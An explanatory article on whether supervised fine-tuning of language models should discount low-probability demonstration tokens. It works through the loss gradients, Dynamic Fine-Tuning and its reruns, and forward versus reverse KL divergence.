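# Whether low-probability tokens in demonstration data are noise to discount or signal to learn

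## What is a low-probability token, and why does ordinary fine-tuning weight it heavily?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a large language model that can already continue text and train it further on demonstrations, each a prompt with a written response for the model to reproduce. The model is trained to predict the response one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to the demonstration's token, and the lower that probability, the more strongly training corrects the model.

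Since 2025, several research groups have proposed weakening the correction at unlikely tokens. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token. The premise is that unlikely tokens are mostly noise or accidents of wording. Critics answer that these tokens may also be the new facts, reasoning steps or unfamiliar safety behaviours that the demonstrations are meant to teach.

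### Tokens and next-token distributions

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. If a model treated them all as equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.00003.

For a given stretch of text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A trained model typically assigns much higher probability to some tokens than to others.

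Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for" from a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it and computes a new distribution for the next position.

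The preferences come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model with no other training tends to continue a prompt rather than reply to it. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capital of Germany. SFT teaches it to answer. Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning in question, whatever training came earlier, though many writers use the term only for a model fresh from pretraining. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

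### Training on the demonstrated text

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that in practice developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions (RLHF Book).

At each position during training, the model receives the prompt and the demonstrated response up to that point, and computes a probability distribution for the next token. The demonstrated token is then added to the context, even if the model would have chosen a different one. This is called teacher forcing, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most fine-tuning on text from outside the model relies on it.

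The token probability, *p*, is therefore the probability of the demonstrated token given the prompt and all the demonstrated tokens before it. Because of this conditioning, an unlikely idea often produces only one low-probability token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and "Darwin" is the most likely token after it. If a demonstration had credited Alfred Russel Wallace instead, "Alfred" would have had a low probability, but the rest of the name would have been likely after it.

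There is no agreed probability below which a token counts as unlikely. In one experiment in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drop every token with *p* under 0.2. Diao and colleagues use a relative threshold in one of their experiments, selecting tokens that rank in the lowest 15 percent on both probability and predictive entropy. A token's probability and entropy values also change during training, since every update changes the model that computes them.

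### The loss and its gradient

The SFT loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, −log *p*. The loss for a response is the sum or average of these values over its tokens. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the same quantity as a comparison between the model's predicted distribution and a "one-hot" target, which puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on everything else in the vocabulary, including good synonyms.

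How hard this loss pulls on the model follows from a short calculation. Let *k* be the demonstrated token and *z* the logits. By the definition of softmax,

loss = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of any token *i*. The first term contributes −1 if *i* is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. So

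∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the demonstrated token, and pᵢ for every other token.

The gradient is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot target. (*Beyond Log Likelihood* prints the expression with the opposite sign, which gives the direction of the update.) Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers each competitor's logit in proportion to the competitor's own probability, a point that *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) stresses. The upward and downward pushes always cancel. In the four-word example, if the demonstration continues with "all", the push is +0.56 on "all", −0.33 on "the", −0.15 on "your" and −0.08 on "that". If it continues with "that", the push is +0.92 on "that", and the largest downward push is −0.44, on "all".

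| Token probability *p* | Loss, −log *p* | Push on the demonstrated token, 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The token at probability 0.01 gets almost ten times the push of the token at 0.9, but the push never exceeds 1. As *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the push rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999. An extremely improbable token therefore gets hardly any more correction at the logits than a merely unlikely one, despite its larger loss.

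SFT gives every token's loss the same weight, 1, as Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*. The imbalance towards unlikely tokens comes from the shape of the logarithm. It grows when most of a response is easy to predict, as is common in long worked solutions. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds a long-tailed distribution of token losses after SFT on such solutions, and identifies the high-loss tail as the main source of the training signal. In a response of 100 tokens, where 95 have a probability of 0.99 and five have a probability of 0.01, the 95 easy tokens together supply a push of 0.95 and the five unlikely ones 4.95, about 84 percent of the total.

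Training, though, changes the logits only through the model's parameters. *ProFit* (2026) proves that the size of the gradient on the parameters has a lower bound that rises as the token's probability falls. The proof assumes that small parameter changes can move the logits in any direction, and it covers only a single token. In practice, each update adds up the gradients of many tokens, some of which cancel, so 1 − *p* is a good guide to the size of one token's gradient but a poorer guide to how much the model changes.

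### Surprisal and predictive entropy

In information theory, −log *p* is called surprisal. It measures how unexpected the demonstrated token was, and it equals the SFT loss on that token.

Predictive entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out the model's next-token distribution is. It equals the average surprisal of a token drawn from that distribution. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Yu and colleagues emphasise that it does not depend on which token the demonstration contains.

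A token can therefore be unlikely in two different situations. In the first, the model gives ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each, and the demonstration contains one of them. The surprisal and the entropy are both 2.30. In the second, the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the only other candidate 0.1, and the demonstration contains the less likely one. The surprisal is again 2.30, but the entropy is only 0.33 because the model strongly favors the other token. Diao and colleagues call this second case a "confident conflict". In their example, the demonstration uses the label "truncated icosahedron" where the model would use "ball".

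In both cases, fine-tuning pushes the demonstrated token up by 0.9 and its rivals down by a total of 0.9. The downward push is split evenly among nine rivals, at 0.1 each, when the model is undecided, but falls entirely on the single favourite when the model is confident.

This explains why two papers seem to disagree. Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts produce very large gradients and uncertain positions produce smaller ones, while *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that high-entropy positions dominate the gradient. The masking paper compares high-entropy positions with positions where the model is confident and right, which have almost no gradient. Diao and colleagues' claim is partly true of the gradient across all the logits, whose length is 1.27 in the confident example above and 0.95 in the undecided one. That gap is modest, and the gradient for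 the demonstrated token's own logit is the same in both examples because it depends only on *p*.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that, without further calibration, surprisal and entropy should not be read as probabilities of being correct. A fluent falsehood can have low surprisal, and a model's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong.

### Six unlikely tokens in one demonstration

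An invented demonstration shows how much can hide behind a small *p*. The prompt comes from the owner of a fictional kiln: "My Tarrow K3 shows code E7 and reads 200 degrees. It cools by 2 degrees a minute with its fan and by 1 without. How long until it reaches 40, and how do I switch off the door lock to open it sooner?" The demonstrated response, with six unlikely tokens in bold, runs:

Code E7 means that the exhaust fan has stopped. With the fan running, the kiln would take roughly 80 minutes to lose 160 degrees. Without it, you should wait 180 minutes. Sorry, I won't explain how to switch off the door lock, because a kiln at that heat can burn you badly.

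For simplicity, count each bold word or number as one token.

| Token | What the base model favours there | Why the token is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | "Code", "The" and other plain openings | A formatting habit of the person who wrote the response |
| exhaust | "thermocouple", or no part in particular | A new fact: pretraining never covered this kiln's fault codes |
| roughly | "about", "around" | An interchangeable wording |
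| But | "To", as the start of instructions for the lock | A reasoning step the model would not take: it would stop at 80 minutes |
| 180 | "160" | An error: 160 degrees at 1 degree a minute takes 160 minutes |
| Sorry | "To", again as the start of instructions | An unfamiliar behaviour, here a refusal |

If all six tokens have a probability of 0.02, each has a surprisal of 3.91 nats, and its logit receives a gradient of magnitude 0.98. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the wrong waiting time as strongly as the fault code. Discounting all six weakens what the model learns about the wrong waiting time, but also about the fault code, the step that doubles the wait, and the refusal.

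Real data is known to contain this mixture, though the proportions vary between sets of demonstrations. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, observe that one demonstration may combine essential reasoning with interchangeable words, formatting conventions, stylistic choices and occasional errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, call low probabilities "inherently ambiguous" because an improbable token may reflect valid knowledge the model has yet to acquire or conflict with something it already has right. They credit the standard loss with training the model on every demonstrated token, including facts and reasoning steps that initially look improbable, but note that it amplifies both kinds of token because it cannot distinguish them.

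Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, does not cleanly separate signal from noise in the kiln response. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* roughly proposes that a demonstrated token may bring valuable information where the model is uncertain, and may be noise where the model confidently prefers a coherent alternative. In the kiln response, the model is confident of "160", and the demonstration is wrong. But it may be just as confident of "To" in the places where the demonstration has "But" and "Sorry", which are what the developer wants. At "roughly", the model is undecided, but the choice of word doesn't matter. Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from entropy. Diao and colleagues reduce the weight of low-entropy positions to protect what the model already knows, while Yu and colleagues want to keep strong emphasis there because they consider a mistake at such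 a position a critical failure.

The disagreement over discounting is about how to treat tokens like these six. Both the standard loss and any rule that only scales it by *p* depend on *p* alone, so neither can keep "exhaust" and drop "180" when the two are equally unlikely.

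## Why did researchers propose discounting these tokens?

If a low probability cannot distinguish a new fact from an error, discounting helps only where errors and accidents of wording are more common than useful surprises, or do more harm than the surprises do good. Lin and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2017 with focal loss, a method for training models to detect objects in images. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct answer and γ is a positive number set in advance. With γ = 2, an example at *p* = 0.9 keeps 1 percent of its loss and one at *p* = 0.01 keeps 98 percent, so training concentrates on what the model gets wrong.

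Kang and Hashimoto took the opposite approach in 2020 with loss truncation, which drops the examples with the highest loss while a model learns to generate text. They reasoned that such examples are often faulty, like a news summary that includes a fact missing from the article. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) acts on single tokens instead of whole examples. Yongliang Wu and colleagues released it in August 2025 in *On the Generalization of SFT* and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They note that DFT inverts focal loss, and explain that underfitting used to be the main problem, whereas large language models are more prone to memorise.

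### How Dynamic Fine-Tuning works

Wu and colleagues developed the method by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of responses with higher rewards. RL often generalises better than SFT to problems unlike those in training, and the researchers looked for the reason in SFT's gradient.

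RL's update direction, the policy gradient, is the average of reward × ∇log *p* over responses drawn from the model, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient in the same form. They work with whole responses, but *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) does it for one token at a time, which is easier to follow. Let *k* be the demonstrated token, and let 1[a = k] equal 1 if token *a* is the demonstrated one and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is a sum over the vocabulary in which only one term survives:

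−∇log pₖ = −Σₐ 1[a = k] ∇log pₐ

Multiplying and dividing each term by pₐ changes nothing:

= −Σₐ pₐ · (1[a = k] / pₐ) · ∇log pₐ

A sum weighted by pₐ is an average over tokens drawn from the model, so

= −E[ (1/pₐ) · 1[a = k] · ∇log pₐ ]

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning can be written as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, multiplied by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. The factor 1/*p* is an importance weight. It is needed because a policy gradient averages over tokens sampled from the model, while the demonstrations came from another source. At *p* = 0.01 the weight is 100. Wu and colleagues argue that such large weights produce oversized gradients, unstable training and overfitting to rare tokens.

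Their remedy is to multiply by *p*, which cancels the weight:

DFT loss = −sg(*p*) log *p*

Here sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the training software treats *p* as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be −*p* log *p*, whose slope changes sign at *p* ≈ 0.37, so training would lower the probability of any demonstrated token already below that value.

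By the chain rule, ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, so *p* ∇log *p* = ∇*p*. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm. The gradient with respect to the demonstrated token's logit shrinks from 1 − *p* under SFT to *p*(1 − *p*) under DFT.

| Token probability *p* | SFT push, 1 − *p* | DFT push, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
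| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

DFT pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of 0.5 and very little on those with a probability near 0 or 1. In the earlier example of 95 tokens at 0.99 and five at 0.01, the five unlikely tokens supply 84 percent of the total push under SFT and 5 percent under DFT. In the kiln response, where all six tokens start at 0.02, DFT gives each token a fiftieth of the push it gets under SFT.

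The change takes one line of code. TRL, a widely used training library, offers it as a setting in version 0.23.0, according to a comment on the Hugging Face page for *On the Generalization of SFT*.

### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues tested DFT mainly on mathematics. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the public collection NuminaMath-CoT, once with SFT and once with DFT. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks 16 times, sampling from its unaltered next-token distribution (a temperature of 1.0). The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

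| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT lowered scores on some of the harder benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88 before fine-tuning, 12.63 after SFT, and 27.08 after DFT. Results vary somewhat between runs. A separate comparison in the same paper lists the model's average score after DFT as 30.67 instead of 31.58, but this difference is small compared with the gap of more than 13 points between SFT and DFT.

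DFT also worked quickly, passing SFT's best final accuracy on the same model within 10 to 20 updates of 256 examples each. A few thousand examples can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, so the early gain probably came from bringing out abilities it already had.

Wu and colleagues trained three models on the top-rated response to each of 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. They tested the models' coding on HumanEval, which uses Python, and MultiPL-E, which covers eight languages.

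| Model | HumanEval: before / SFT / DFT | MultiPL-E: before / SFT / DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 / 41.5 / 45.7 | 40.05 / 39.10 / 41.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4 / 51.8 / 56.7 | 48.39 / 50.52 / 53.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 / 54.9 / 67.7 | 57.76 / 57.62 / 62.30 |

SFT made all three models worse on HumanEval, so DFT leads there partly because it avoids that damage. But in JavaScript, DFT scored below SFT on all three models. Wu and colleagues also report that DFT lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. They found that the tokens that are least likely after DFT training are mostly common words and punctuation.

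### Do unlikely tokens make the gradient explode?

The factor 1/*p* cancels out on average, so it looks dangerous only in isolation. The model generates the demonstrated token with probability *p*, so the weight of 1/*p* applies only a fraction *p* of the time. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* makes this objection in an appendix and adds that the factor does not make SFT's gradient at the logits unbounded.

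If someone estimated the gradient by sampling tokens from the model, the variance would grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. When *p* = 0.01, about 99 draws in 100 miss the demonstrated token and contribute nothing, and the remaining one contributes 100 times the true gradient. The average is right, but the variance is 99 times the square of the gradient. SFT avoids this variance because it reads the demonstrated token from the data and computes that token's gradient directly.

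The claim has still spread. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute unbounded variance to SFT's implicit reward, and *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DFT as a variance correction. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, write of "gradient explosion" and report an experiment in which training became volatile when they removed the part of their method that limits the weight on unlikely tokens. But their method scores a group of responses against each other and lowers the probability of those that score below average. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response is a different operation from SFT, which only raises the probability of the demonstrated token.

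Reading a reward into the SFT gradient is also less informative than it seems, because many rewards give the same gradient. In RL, subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that this holds for SFT too. Subtracting 1 gives the demonstrated token a coefficient of 1/*p* − 1 and every other token −1, so the reward is no longer sparse, but the update is identical. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same policy-gradient view, subtracts the model's current success rate on the question, and gets a weight of 1 minus that rate. This puts the most weight on questions the model usually fails, which is close to the reverse of DFT.

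The experiments provide little support for the derivation. Wu and colleagues derive a weight for the whole response, equal to the product of its token probabilities. For a response of 400 tokens, each with probability 0.8, that product is about 10⁻³⁹. They instead weight each token separately for numerical stability, following a common practice in RL. In their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whole-response weights gave an average score of 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which avoids the tiny numbers, gave 17.21, still below plain SFT. Token-level weights gave 31.58. DFT's success thus depends on discounting particular tokens within a response, which the derivation does not justify.

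### Reasons that survive the objection

GOLD, which Pang and He published in 2021, arrived at the weight *p* before DFT, and on sounder grounds. Its objective is to maximise the expected reward of what the model itself would write, but its only data are demonstrations, so the importance weight is the model's probability divided by the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, GOLD assumes that each of *N* demonstrations has probability 1/*N*. The weight becomes *N* times the model's probability, which is DFT's weight up to a constant.

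*One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples several tokens from the model at each position and rewards those that match the demonstration. If non-matching tokens receive zero reward, the method is equivalent to DFT, because the share of samples that match approximates *p*, the model's probability for the demonstrated token.

DFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward for reproducing the demonstrated token. This objective is coherent, but it is not obvious why anyone should want it. Like SFT, it treats a good synonym as a failure, and it gives very little weight to tokens the model almost never produces, however important they are. Zhu and colleagues also prove that DFT maximises a tighter lower bound on the RL objective than SFT does whenever the model gives different demonstrations different probabilities. However, they found that a model trained with DFT drifts steadily away from its starting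 distribution, which loosens the bound and makes training less stable.

Other reasons concern the data and don't depend on RL. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT may work by ignoring noise. They cite an imitation-learning method by Sasaki and Yamashina that gives less weight to demonstrated actions to which a previously trained model assigns low probability, on the grounds that actions that are hard to model are often mistakes. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives a reason that applies even to flawless data. When many responses are valid, pushing every demonstrated response towards probability 1 fits the model to whichever ones happened to be sampled. DFT's loss is also lowest at *p* = 1, so any protection it gives comes from raising the probability of unlikely tokens slowly. *InfoSFT* also warns that DFT may give too little weight to examples that would teach the model something new.

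Most of the gain comes from not learning the unlikely tokens. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss but dropped every token with *p* below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 32.04, compared with 17.00 when trained on all tokens and 32.75 with the loss −*p*, which has the same gradient as DFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.16 with the tokens dropped and 36.51 with −*p*. The remaining tokens kept their full SFT weight, so the exact cancellation of 1/*p* is not needed for the gain.

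It is less clear whether those tokens are noise in the sense of errors, because wrong answers in the demonstrations can explain only part of the effect. Wu and colleagues also trained on about 45,000 prompts from OpenR1-Math, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after an automatic checker had removed the wrong ones. SFT reached 29.16 and DFT 38.19. The gap narrowed from 13.6 points to 9.0, as one would expect if DFT had been compensating for bad data, but it remained large. They also had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer the training questions itself and kept about 140,000 correct responses. SFT on these gave 23.97 and DFT 35.43, so discounting unlikely tokens helped by more than 11 points even though the model had sampled those tokens itself and they had led to right answers.

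### Independent reruns

Several groups have repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Li, Qiu and colleagues used the loss −*p* in nearly the original setting. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters, and averaged three runs. A user on the Hugging Face page trained with different software, ms-swift, and tested only on MATH500. Gan and colleagues included SFT and DFT among the baselines for their method.

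| Rerun | Test | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Log Likelihood* | Average of five benchmarks | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* | Average of the same five | 10.15 | 15.41 | 32.31 |
| Hugging Face user | MATH500 | 31.24 | 42.66 | 56.81 |
| Gan and colleagues | MATH | 46.54 | 60.66 | 64.35 |

DFT scores higher than SFT in every row, but the margin in the last row is much smaller. Gan and colleagues and the original paper by Wu and colleagues both test on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Their scores after DFT are similar, at 36.40 and 38.13, but after SFT Gan and colleagues report 31.25 and Wu and colleagues report 18.75. The model's score before either kind of training also differs, at 30.16 in one paper and 19.38 in the other. That difference can only come from the evaluation, meaning the prompt format, the sampling or the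 grading. Some of DFT's reported advantage must therefore depend on how the test was run.

Prompt format is a likely contributor. Wu and colleagues put every question in each model's default chat template, which marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Several of their models had little or no training in answering questions in this format. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 1.00 percent before fine-tuning, and Li, Qiu and colleagues got 0.91. Scores this low may partly reflect whether the model finishes its answer in a form the grader recognises, which a few fine-tuning steps can fix. When Gan and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, SFT scored 46.51 on MATH and DFT scored 47.01. In the original experiment, which used the base version of DeepSeekMath, DFT scored nearly twice as high as SFT.

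Sampling at temperature 1.0 may favor DFT as well. If a model has a 1 percent chance of generating a token that ruins the solution at each step, it gets through a 400-token solution without one 1.8 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it does so 67 percent of the time. Concentrating probability on the most likely tokens lowers that risk even if the reasoning doesn't improve. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* provides some indirect evidence. Its method, SCALE, adjusts the strength of a finished SFT update solely to make the model's predictions less spread out, regardless of which tokens are correct. It averaged 37.83 over three runs, above DFT's 32.31.

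Learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update, is another possible confounder. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) observes that both learning and forgetting are sensitive to it, while some studies compare methods under one fixed recipe. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) obtained moderate gains from SFT just by cutting the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for one model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for another. Wu and colleagues tested four rates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. DFT beat SFT at all four, and both methods did worse at the two extremes. They did not test rates as low as those in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, but SFT's decline at 1 × 10⁻⁵ gives little reason to expect that a lower rate would help it. DFT's advantage comes from changing the relative weights of the tokens, not from making updates smaller overall. Their optimizer, AdamW, scales updates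 by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking every gradient equally would change almost nothing.

The code results have held up less well. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* trained three models with LoRA on 75,197 programming examples and averaged their scores on two versions of HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of Python problems. DFT beat ordinary LoRA training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 32.81 to 30.19, but lost on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 42.22 to 43.22. On Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary training raised the score from 39.70 to 45.72, while DFT reached only 40.04, losing nearly all of that gain.

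*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off on synthetic tasks with controlled difficulty and amounts of data. DFT had a smaller generalisation gap than SFT and could outperform it when there were too few examples for their difficulty. But DFT gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability, and on highly complex data this limited how well it could fit the demonstrations.

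## Does discounting make a model copy the commonest answer and drop the rarer ones?

Demonstrators often give different answers to the same question, or to questions so similar that a model treats them alike. The ordinary SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation as often as the demonstrators did, while the DFT loss is lowest when the model always gives the most common one.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

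Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and swapping the two generally changes the result. Let P be the distribution of what the demonstrators write at some position, and Q the model's distribution there.

forward KL = Σ P log(P/Q)

reverse KL = Σ Q log(Q/P)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model's distribution Q equals the demonstrators' distribution P, and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over what the demonstrators write, so it grows without limit as the model's probability for any of their continuations approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over what the model writes. It is large when the model often writes something the demonstrators almost never write, but leaving out one of their continuations increases it only slightly.

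Suppose the demonstrators choose among three continuations with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Neither of these two models matches them:

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.700, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Forward KL favours the first model, which keeps all three continuations. Reverse KL favours the second, which has nearly lost the third. A peak in a distribution is a mode, so researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". The choice matters most when a model cannot match P exactly. According to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), both directions should lead to the same distribution in a simple setting without that limit, although reverse KL moves probability more aggressively during training.

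SFT minimises forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. Splitting the logarithm gives

forward KL = −Σ P log Q − H(P)

The first term is the average SFT loss. The second, H(P), is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices. Training cannot change H(P), so any drop in the SFT loss lowers forward KL by the same amount. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) makes the same argument for whole responses written by a teacher model. In the example, H(P) is 0.90. The SFT loss cannot fall below that value, and reaches it only when the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

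### What each loss aims at

DFT has the same gradient as the loss 1 − *p*. Averaged over the demonstrations in the example, that loss is

1 − (0.6 q₁ + 0.3 q₂ + 0.1 q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the model's probabilities. The expression in brackets is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it cannot exceed 0.6, and it gets there only when q₁ = 1. The loss is then 0.4. A model that matches the demonstrators' frequencies has a loss of 0.54.

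DFT would therefore move a model that already matches the data away from it. Averaged over the data, DFT's push on the logit of continuation *i* is qᵢ(Pᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼqⱼ), which is positive only when Pᵢ is above the weighted average Σⱼ Pⱼqⱼ. When the model matches the data, that average is 0.46 and the pushes are +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036, while the SFT pushes, Pᵢ − qᵢ, are all zero.

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues study the family of losses (1 − *p*^a)/a, which approaches −log *p* as *a* approaches 0 and equals 1 − *p* at *a* = 1. The gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by *p*^a, so values of *a* between 0 and 1 discount low-probability tokens more mildly than 1 − *p* does. For these values, the average loss is lowest when Pᵢqᵢ^(a−1) is the same for every continuation, which makes qᵢ proportional to Pᵢ^(1/(1−a)). At *a* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the model's probabilities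 are proportional to the squares of the demonstrators' frequencies.

| Weight on each token | Commonest (0.6) | Second (0.3) | Rarest (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| *p*^0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| *p*^0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.0000001 |
| *p* (DFT) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real training stops well short of these optima, and under DFT the starting point matters a great deal. Suppose the base model gives the three continuations probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, so that it strongly favours the one the demonstrators use least. SFT pushes the first logit up by 0.59. DFT pushes it up by 0.005, and at first it pushes the second continuation harder than the first. A short DFT run could easily leave the model with its old favourite. (Reverse KL can have a similar weakness: with it, a model in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) barely learned new facts.)

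The most common token doesn't always belong to the most common answer, either. Suppose ten people demonstrate a reply to "Is the kiln safe to open?", and four begin with "No", three with "Yes" and three with "Sure". The DFT loss is lowest when the model always begins with "No", even though six of the ten people said the kiln was safe.

### Is DFT a form of reverse KL?

DFT is mode-seeking, but its objective is different from reverse KL. The two are easy to confuse because DFT's inventors presented it as a correction that brings SFT closer to RL, and a common shorthand treats RL as a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this shorthand, and describes SFT as a mode-covering forward-KL objective.

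The difference is clearest for a single demonstration, which puts probability 1 on one token and 0 on all others. Reverse KL then includes a term Q log(Q/0) for every other token, which is infinite if the model gives that token any probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so reverse KL is infinite for any language model and cannot be minimised. The loss 1 − *p* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The demonstrated token contributes 1 − *p*, the other tokens together contribute another 1 − *p*, and half the total is 1 − *p*.

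Total variation distance is reasonable to minimise. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) fitted a single bell curve to data with two unequal peaks. Minimising forward KL produced a wide, flat curve that covered both peaks and the empty region between them, while minimising total variation produced a curve centred on the larger peak. But they also prove that averaging the distance to each demonstrated token gives only an upper bound on the distance to the demonstrators' distribution. In the three-way example, a model that matches the demonstrators has a true distance of 0 and a bound of 0.54. A model that always gives the most common continuation has a true distance of 0.4 and a bound of 0.4. Minimising the bound therefore selects the second model, even though it is further from the demonstrators.

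Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) nevertheless reached DFT's gradient from reverse KL, through several approximations, in *MixCE*, two years before DFT appeared. Reverse KL is the sum of the reverse cross-entropy, −Σ Q log P, which is lowest when the model always gives the most common continuation, and Σ Q log Q, which is lower when the model spreads its probability more evenly. They dropped the second term and replaced log P with P, because P is unknown and the replacement let them estimate the gradient from demonstrations alone. The resulting objective is to maximise Σ PQ, the chance that the model's continuation agrees with a demonstrator's. When this is approximated token by token, its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by *p*. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the objective is no longer reverse cross-entropy after the replacement.

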